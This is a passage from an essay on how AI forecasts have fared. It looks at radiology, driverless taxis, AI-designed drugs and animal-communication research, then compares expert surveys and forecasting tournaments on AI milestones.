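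Imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital images and radiologists were getting faster. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

However, the result depends heavily on the 36 per cent figure. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If reading took up 80 per cent of their time, instant reading would let each do five times as much, and demand would be very unlikely to keep up.

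The law has also protected radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final decision. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made alone, because a single fault could harm thousands of patients. A few systems do work without a doctor. One, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage and rejects poor photographs, and its maker promises to pay for harm caused by its errors. This arrangement seems workable for one disease and one kind of photograph, but extending it to everything a radiologist reads would take many separate approvals.

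Hinton has revised his view twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had been wrong because he hadn't realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student, a radiologist who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans.

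He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026), and he may be right. But a prediction that gets the direction right and the date wrong amounts only to the weaker of Dana's claims, that AI will bring something sooner. That claim wouldn't have justified telling medical students in 2016 to choose another career.

Gans goes too far in concluding that other workers should worry less because radiologists, who seemed the most exposed to AI, are thriving. Programmers, for example, have no equivalent of Medicare's rule to protect them. Radiologists aren't clearly safe either. A study published in NEJM AI in November 2026, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*, found that 96 per cent of Medicare's payments for diagnostic radiology go to services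 that don't require a doctor's physical presence, compared with 7 per cent for dermatology. The study didn't test whether software could provide those services safely, but if software ever can, radiologists will have little besides the law and rising demand to protect them.

### Driving

Car and technology companies made bolder promises about driverless cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial use by 2021, in a taxi or ride-sharing service. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

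The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives, 18 of which were for 2025 or earlier. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of those 18 had come true by the start of 2026.

The executives could point to real progress. After 2012, deep learning beat older methods of recognising objects in images, and test cars were soon covering long distances on public roads. We can safely assume that a person who drives well for an hour in Phoenix could also cope with a street festival or a fallen tree. The executives seem to have assumed much the same about cars.

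Brooks criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He argues that we go wrong when we take a machine's performance on one task as evidence of the broad competence a person would need to do it. When we see a person perform a task, we have a good idea of what else they can do. Someone who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person could eat one. A program can produce the same caption without being able to answer either question.

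Brooks saw a good example outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on his steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. An empty car from Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Three times Brooks had to stop it by walking straight at it, and it backed up, waited and tried again. He thinks a human driver would have understood the situation and turned round, and he suspects the car finally did so only because a remote worker directed it.

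Waymo's cars are nevertheless a commercial service. At the end of 2025 they carried passengers in five American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. An estimate from that August put the fleet at about 1,800 cars. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026. In the middle of that year, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he expected it to succeed, although safety incidents had led Waymo to stop using freeways in May. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service in two cities. Tesla had started in Austin with about 30 cars and an employee in each. The three fleets together were very far short of the million cars Musk had predicted.

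The slowest step has been handling unusual situations, and the companies got round part of it by using people. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for advice when they are unsure. Brooks says the companies don't publish how often this happens, but that people believe it is every few miles. A company can afford that. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day and asked for help every four miles, they would make 25,000 requests a day. At half a minute each, 26 people working eight-hour shifts could answer them all, whereas a taxi firm would need at least 1,000 drivers. (These figures are invented, apart from the "few miles".)

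In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked the streets. A system that works well on an average day can still fail under unusual conditions, and the executives had no record of such failures from which to judge how long they would take to fix.

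### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has also made dated predictions of his own. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list covering driving, robots and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. Most of the entries give the earliest year in which something could happen:

| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo aiming for 10 |
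| Driverless taxis in one major city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this in San Francisco |
| Electric cars make up 30 per cent of car sales | 2027 | under 8.5 per cent in 2025 |

Many readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic. He now says he was slightly too optimistic overall. His record is much better than the executives', but a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right, because it is correct even if the event happens thirty years after the date or never happens. Brooks was right that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of sales before 2027, but someone who used his date to plan a battery factory would have been badly misled.

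The 2032 prediction is the hardest to score. Brooks admits that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he described about eight years before his date. He doesn't count this as a miss, because the cars rely on remote staff and are still limited in where they stop, rarely dropping him at his own door. He says that in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that no person would intervene. That is a fair reading of the companies' original promises. But a passenger who gets into a taxi with an empty driver's seat would probably say that driverless taxis have arrived, and by that standard his date was several years too late. For the 50-city prediction, he counts services with remote staff because he thinks that prediction will hold either way.

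Waymo's growth gives a rough check on that. If it doubled from five cities to ten in 2026 and kept doubling every year, it would have 20 in 2027, 40 in 2028 and 80 in 2029, passing 50 a year or so after the earliest date Brooks allowed. This forecast is based on a trend within the target domain, although the trend is very short.

Brooks argues that new research ideas, excitement about them, large-scale use and changes to the whole economy each happen at their own pace. He thinks the general mistake is to see one of these moving quickly and assume that the others will too. He also refuses to make predictions about subjects he doesn't know. He nearly forecast a collapse in the price of Bitcoin in 2018, but left it out because he had no expertise.

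His best prediction about AI research came from thinking about the first of those speeds. He said that the "next big thing" after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had probably already published the crucial paper. Language models filled that role in 2023, and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

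### Medicines

AlphaFold is a strong example of AI solving a scientific problem sooner than experts expected. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 contest, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

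Someone extrapolating in 2018 from the base rate for such problems would have missed AlphaFold 2's success at predicting protein structures in 2020. But the results of the CASP contest gave some warning, because DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold had already won by a clear margin in 2018. People who followed the contest had a trend in protein structure prediction itself to extrapolate from.

In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said on the American television programme 60 Minutes that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", which means by about 2035. He based this partly on AlphaFold and partly on how much he expected AI to shorten drug design, from years to months or even weeks.

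Design is only the beginning. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug trials from 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

| Stage | Average length | Drugs that reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 2.3 years | 52 per cent |
| Phase 2 (first real test of whether it works) | 3.6 years | 29 per cent |
| Phase 3 (large trials) | 3.3 years | 58 per cent |
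| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91 per cent (approved) |

The four stages take 10.5 years, and multiplying the percentages gives about an 8 per cent chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches patients. If finding the molecule takes another five years and AI reduces this to almost nothing, the whole process would take about 10.5 years instead of 15.5. A drug that entered phase 1 at the end of 2026 and moved at the average pace would reach patients in mid-2037, about two years after Hassabis's decade ends.

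Hassabis's forecasts for his own drug company show how hard it is to predict even the early dates. He runs Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In January 2025 he said he expected drugs designed by AI to be in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected the company's first trials by the end of 2026. A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. But Hassabis was forecasting less than a year ahead, and he was perhaps the person best placed to judge the project's progress.

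Another company, Insilico Medicine, has gone further with rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein the drug should block and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. In June 2025 it published the results of a phase 2a trial, a small early test, with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

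This is an encouraging result for a disease whose existing drugs mostly slow the decline. However, the trial mainly tested safety, and with so few patients in each group, the difference could be partly due to chance. Even if a phase 3 trial had begun on the day of publication, the average times would put approval in early 2030. The 18 months of AI work would then have been a small part of a project lasting more than a decade.

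AI could still greatly increase the share of drugs that succeed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 and about 40 per cent passed phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 per cent of drugs entering phase 1 would reach patients, more than twice the usual share. But the phase 2 figure comes from only about ten drugs, and companies may have started with diseases and proteins that biologists already understood well.

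Hassabis's prediction has nine years left. Amodei's argument that highly effective drugs need shorter trials also applies to it, and the averages above could become outdated if regulators changed the rules. But "the end of disease" would require cures for thousands of conditions, including some, like Alzheimer's, whose causes are still disputed. One drug approved in 2030 would therefore be very weak evidence that all the other cures would follow by 2035.

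### Animal communication

People have made confident claims about Dana's subject too. Aza Raskin co-founded the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal calls. In 2023 he predicted that people would "very soon" be able to build AI that imitates animal communication as well as it imitates human voices. He also said AI would soon pass a "finch, crow or whale Turing test", meaning the animals couldn't tell they were talking to a machine. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals* quotes both remarks. Neither includes a year, so nobody can say he has missed his date. Dana's prediction is better in that respect because it names a year, 2030, and so could turn out to be wrong.

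Raskin bases this argument on a 2017 discovery by two research groups, who found a way to translate between human languages without any translated texts to learn from. A program represents each word of a language as a point in an imaginary space, placing words close together if people use them in similar ways. "Mother" is near "daughter" and far from "gravel". The program does the same for a second language, then rotates one cloud of points until it matches the other. Words that land in the same place are probably translations of each other.

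The method works because people everywhere talk about mothers, food and weather, and the words for these things relate to each other in similar ways across languages. Raskin suspects that animals may share some of these concepts, with expressions for "grief" or "hungry". He may be right about a few of them. But if sperm whales mostly communicate about things that matter only to them, their cloud won't match ours however good the program is. The method also requires knowing where one word ends and the next begins, which researchers are still working out for whales.

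Project CETI, a large research effort on the sperm whales of the Caribbean island of Dominica, has made progress on that. Sperm whales communicate with codas, short patterns of clicks. The project's lead biologist, Shane Gero, has spent nearly twenty years recording the whales and noting what they were doing. In an early test, a neural network identified a small number of individual whales from their codas with 99 per cent accuracy. In 2024 the project's researchers analysed nearly 9,000 codas and found that the whales combine 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, with finer variations, into a much larger set of codas than biologists had recognised. They called this a phonetic alphabet, a slightly misleading name because nobody knows whether the parts carry meaning.

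The Earth Species Project has built models that work across many species. One separates the overlapping voices of several animals in a recording, and another lets biologists ask questions about recordings in ordinary language. In an April 2026 account of the field, the organisation wrote that models can find possible patterns in the calls, but researchers still have to test them with experiments, such as playing calls to animals and watching how they respond.

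The organisation lists recent research on elephants among the field's successes. A statistical model identified which elephant a call was addressed to 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance, which suggested that the calls contained something like names. Researchers tested this by playing recorded calls to 17 wild elephants, who reacted more strongly to calls originally addressed to them. A faster computer would hardly have shortened this fieldwork, which confirmed only one kind of signal in one species.

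Field experiments and a shortage of recordings labeled with what the animals were doing have therefore limited the pace so far. A more basic problem is that researchers haven't agreed what would count as success. About 50 people, including biologists, AI researchers and a science fiction writer, met at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico to work out criteria for having decoded an animal's communication. Keen reports in *Field Notes* that they produced a draft list and several open questions, including how far decoding is even possible.

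The Coller-Dolittle Prize offers a choice of a $10 million investment or $500,000 in cash to anyone who achieves two-way communication with an animal without the animal realising it is dealing with people. It also awards $100,000 a year for progress. The first yearly prize, in 2025, went to a team that found whistles shared by several dolphins in Florida, including one that may be an alarm.

The main prize and Raskin's Turing test both depend on whether the animal responds, which doesn't require translation. A hunter with a wooden duck call can already exchange calls with a duck without understanding them. Raskin himself predicts that people will be able to communicate with animals before they understand them. If a machine exchanges codas with a whale for an hour in 2029 and nobody can say what they meant, Raskin could claim success, but Dana's prediction of a translation would remain unfulfilled.

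### Why the dates failed, or haven't yet

| Application | Predicted date | Position in late 2026 | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI reads some common scans well; doctors still make nearly all final decisions | Covering every type of scan, then legal approval |
| Driving | Mostly 2025 or earlier | Driverless taxis in a small number of American cities | Unusual situations |
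| Medicines | About 2035 | Drugs designed with AI have reached phase 2 trials | Trials in people |
| Animal communication | "Soon", said in 2023 | Patterns in calls, but no translation | Finding out what calls mean |

The driving deadlines were missed because the technology wasn't good enough. In 2020 no company had a million cars that could safely drive themselves, and changing the law wouldn't have produced them. Hinton's five-year prediction for radiology failed for the same reason, because in 2021 no software could read the full range of scans. For the tasks that software now does well, deployment is delayed while hospitals wait for approval, insurance and evidence from their own patients. A forecaster who had known in 2016 exactly how accurate the pneumonia models would become could still have been wrong about radiologists' jobs.

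Some of the slow steps were easier to foresee than others. The length of drug trials was public knowledge long before AlphaFold. A forecaster in 2016 could have learned what radiologists do by following one around for a day. Gans and his co-authors did look into this for their 2018 book, *Prediction Machines*, and identified five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, including overruling the machine. The slow step in driving was much harder to foresee, because nobody could list in advance the strange situations a car would meet. For whale communication, we don't yet know whether anyone can complete the slowest step.

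Four cases are far too few for a base rate, and they are not a random sample. People still talk about Hinton's remark because it was so confident and turned out so badly. If radiologists had disappeared by 2021, fewer articles would have been written about it. People also tend to lose interest in predictions that come true. The app Merlin can now identify more than 1,000 bird species from their calls, and machines make 94 per cent of the moderation decisions on Facebook. Someone may well have predicted the correct year for both without anybody recording it. To estimate how often such predictions fail, researchers would need a list compiled before the results were known, like Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations.

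A prediction that misses its date can still be more accurate than a sceptic's. Suppose that without deep learning, driverless taxis would have arrived in 2050. If we count San Francisco in 2024 as their arrival, an executive who promised them for 2020 was wrong by about four years, while a sceptic who said in 2016 that deep learning would not change the date would have been wrong by 26.

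## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments show

People remember Hinton's forecast about radiologists partly because it went wrong. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this selection bias by asking many people the same questions in advance and keeping every answer. Respondents give probabilities, or the year by which they think an event has an even chance of happening, so anyone can score the forecasts later. Most of the AI forecasts that have come due are about how well systems do in tests, and very few are about what AI will do in hospitals, factories or field biology.

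### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, and others when machines will be able to perform every occupation. The table shows the years by which each group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening.

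| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main figures. The researchers answered in December 2024, so even the newest forecast dates are nearly two years old.

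The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 12 years closer, to 2042, in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts notes that only fourteen months separated the last two surveys, but ChatGPT was released in that time. If the researchers had already allowed for that kind of progress, one product would not have changed their answers so much. Judged by their 2023 answers, their 2022 forecast was too late. The 2042 date may also be wrong, since another surprise could move it in either direction.

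### Early, on time or late

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but AI Impacts also asks about more than thirty narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast for those tasks have arrived. The 2016 survey forecasts below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the 2023 survey, the forecasts of 2028 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the two about mathematics come from VentureBeat.

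| Survey | Task | Even chance by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late |
| 2016 | Translate as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2024 | About on time |
| 2016 | Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Early |
| 2016 | Drive a truck | 2027 | Not due |
| 2023 | Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 | Probably early |
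| 2023 | Download and fine-tune a language model | 2028 | Probably early |
| 2023 | Make a song that passes for a popular musician's | 2028 | Hard to judge |
| 2023 | Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Partly done |
| 2023 | Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Early, if the proofs stand |

Four milestones came early, one came on time, one came late, and we can't settle the other three. The Millennium problem milestone came about 24 years before its forecast date. The theorem milestone looks equally early, since Gowers would have recommended OpenAI's unit distance paper to a leading journal. But the full question requires a system to produce such work routinely and to come up with the theorems itself, and it was Erdős who posed the unit distance problem.

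However, this count overstates how often the researchers predicted dates that were too late. A milestone predicted for 2050 can already have been reached early, but it can't be late until after 2050. Averaging only the conjectures that somebody has solved has the same problem. Of the three milestones whose predicted dates have arrived, one was early, one was about on time and one was late. Good forecasters would get much the same result, but three milestones are far too few to distinguish them from bad ones.

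The late task is the only physical one of the three. A robot has to pick up a crumpled shirt and fold it as fast as a shop worker, which no robot could do in 2022.

### Every task and every occupation

In the newest survey, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 56 years later than the date for their doing every task. AI Impacts asked when machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had made the switch, so the gap should not be read as the time needed to put capable machines to work. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do the surgeon's job too. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task.

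Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap could arise without any of them contradicting himself. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording may account for some of it.

One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of work with a clear beginning and end, such as translating a page or proving a theorem. Before answering about every occupation, researchers had to consider particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. That would remind them of the kind of work Hinton left out when he thought about radiologists. If this is right, an expert who pictures a task will give a much earlier date than one who pictures the whole job, and anyone making the timing inference is usually picturing a task. But the gap is a difference between two groups'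 answers, so we can't use it to work out how many years an application takes.

Forecast dates also depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the number of years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers tended to imply later dates.

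The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. For example, if three people expect a milestone in 2030, 2040 and 2200, the median date is 2040 but the mean is 2090. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for full automation was 100 years, while the combined curve gave about 120.

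### Who answered

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers who find the future of AI exciting or frightening may have been more likely to reply, and their predicted dates could differ from those of other researchers.

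The invitations also missed some of the people closest to the newest systems. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences it uses. According to Portfolio, the authors think these companies' staff are probably underrepresented. Including more of them might well have made the predicted dates earlier. It is harder to say whether the predictions would have been more accurate, because company staff see unreleased systems but also have reasons to believe in their employer's product.

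*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that AI researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, so we can't check the experts' calibration on that question.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has a better test of calibration. Between June and October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

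One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares that result, and scores on three benchmarks, with the chance that each group had given to what happened:

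| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |

The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores about 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

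One bad score is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 times. The four results together are stronger evidence. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, we would expect fewer than one of the four outcomes to happen, but all four did. The questions weren't independent, though. Language models improved much faster than the participants expected, and that one mistake would have made all four forecasts too low.

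The same people made the opposite mistake about energy by expecting too much progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

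Both energy questions concern physical equipment that companies have to pay for and build, so they are closer to an application than a test score is. Neither is about AI, and two examples can't establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to call these forecasters simply too cautious about technology. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions and further off on both energy questions, because they expected more progress each time.

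Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast was no better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple methods. Dana can't use the trend method on whale calls, because she has no trend to extend.

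Better forecasting skill might not help much. Dominus (2026) looks at ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where traders bet on events, and for these the forecasters are given the market price, which can be read as a probability. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the market price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. The institute that runs ForecastBench had claimed in July that AI had caught up with superforecasters. That may be true, but on the market questions neither added much to what traders already knew.

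### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists and other experts who work on AI, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because the surveys are so frequent, their forecasts can be checked much sooner than those from AI Impacts.

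The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark that uses problems from programming contests. The median forecast for the best score on its hard problems in 2026 was 14 per cent, but the actual score was 33 per cent.

The experts disagreed widely about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. We can compare these answers with what happened in 2026 by assuming a constant hazard rate over 15 years. An 81 per cent chance by 2040 is then about 10.5 per cent a year, and 30 per cent is about 2.4 per cent a year, so even an expert who gave 81 per cent would have thought a solution in 2026 unlikely. An expert who expected AI to keep improving would have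 put more of the chance in the 2030s, making 2026 even less likely.

Most of LEAP's questions about applications have longer deadlines. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the public. That will be a useful test when it comes due, although it measures how much workers use AI, not whether they finish sooner. LEAP has published no resolved forecasts for medicine, driving or energy to compare with its coding result.

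One of the panel's questions treats progress in software and progress in robotics as a package, which is a serious fault for anyone interested in particular applications. The question offers experts several descriptions of AI in 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects to the one with the least progress, in which AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and also does fairly standard work in homes and factories. A person who expects excellent literature reviews but no useful household robots has no description to choose.

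### A date that moved later

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the community's date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to 2028 while benchmark scores were rising. That looks odd if better scores bring general AI closer. But a single system has to meet four conditions before the question resolves:

- pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
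- score at least 90 per cent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- do well on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The date depends on when the last condition is met. Progress on research mathematics doesn't help with the video game, and no amount of progress can show that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT papers. Somebody also has to organise the Turing test. AI companies have little reason to spend money on any of this, so the date may depend more on whether anyone tries to meet the conditions than on how capable AI is.

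The date can also slip without anyone becoming more pessimistic. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and an even chance of success within two years would predict 2027 in 2025 and, if the problem were still unsolved, 2028 in 2026. The move from 2027 to 2028 is therefore only weak evidence that Metaculus users had lost confidence in AI.

### The direction of the errors

In recent years, AI researchers, superforecasters and the LEAP panel have all underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks and contests, and some of their errors were very large. Anyone who relied on their forecasts to date a milestone in mathematics should now move that date earlier.

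The evidence doesn't support correcting their forecasts for applications in the same way. The tournament's forecasters expected hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, and car executives expected driverless taxis too soon. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were also far more accurate for computing than for anything else. A benchmark forecast goes wrong when the forecaster misjudges the AI, but a forecast about medicines can also go wrong because she misjudges the clinical trials. Learning that AI had won olympiad gold years earlier than forecast would give her no reason to expect shorter trials.

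We can't yet measure how large the errors on applications are, or in which direction they usually fall, because so few long-range forecasts have come due. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. We also can't rely on the forecasters who have done best so far, because they don't share a view of long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on those risks.

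The survey question closest to Dana's prediction is from 2016. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to translate a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts, using only one document that exists in both languages. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the few dozen who answered gave a 50% chance of this by about 2033. That date may be too late, as their forecasts about mathematics were. But Dana has neither the human language nor the translated document that the question assumes.
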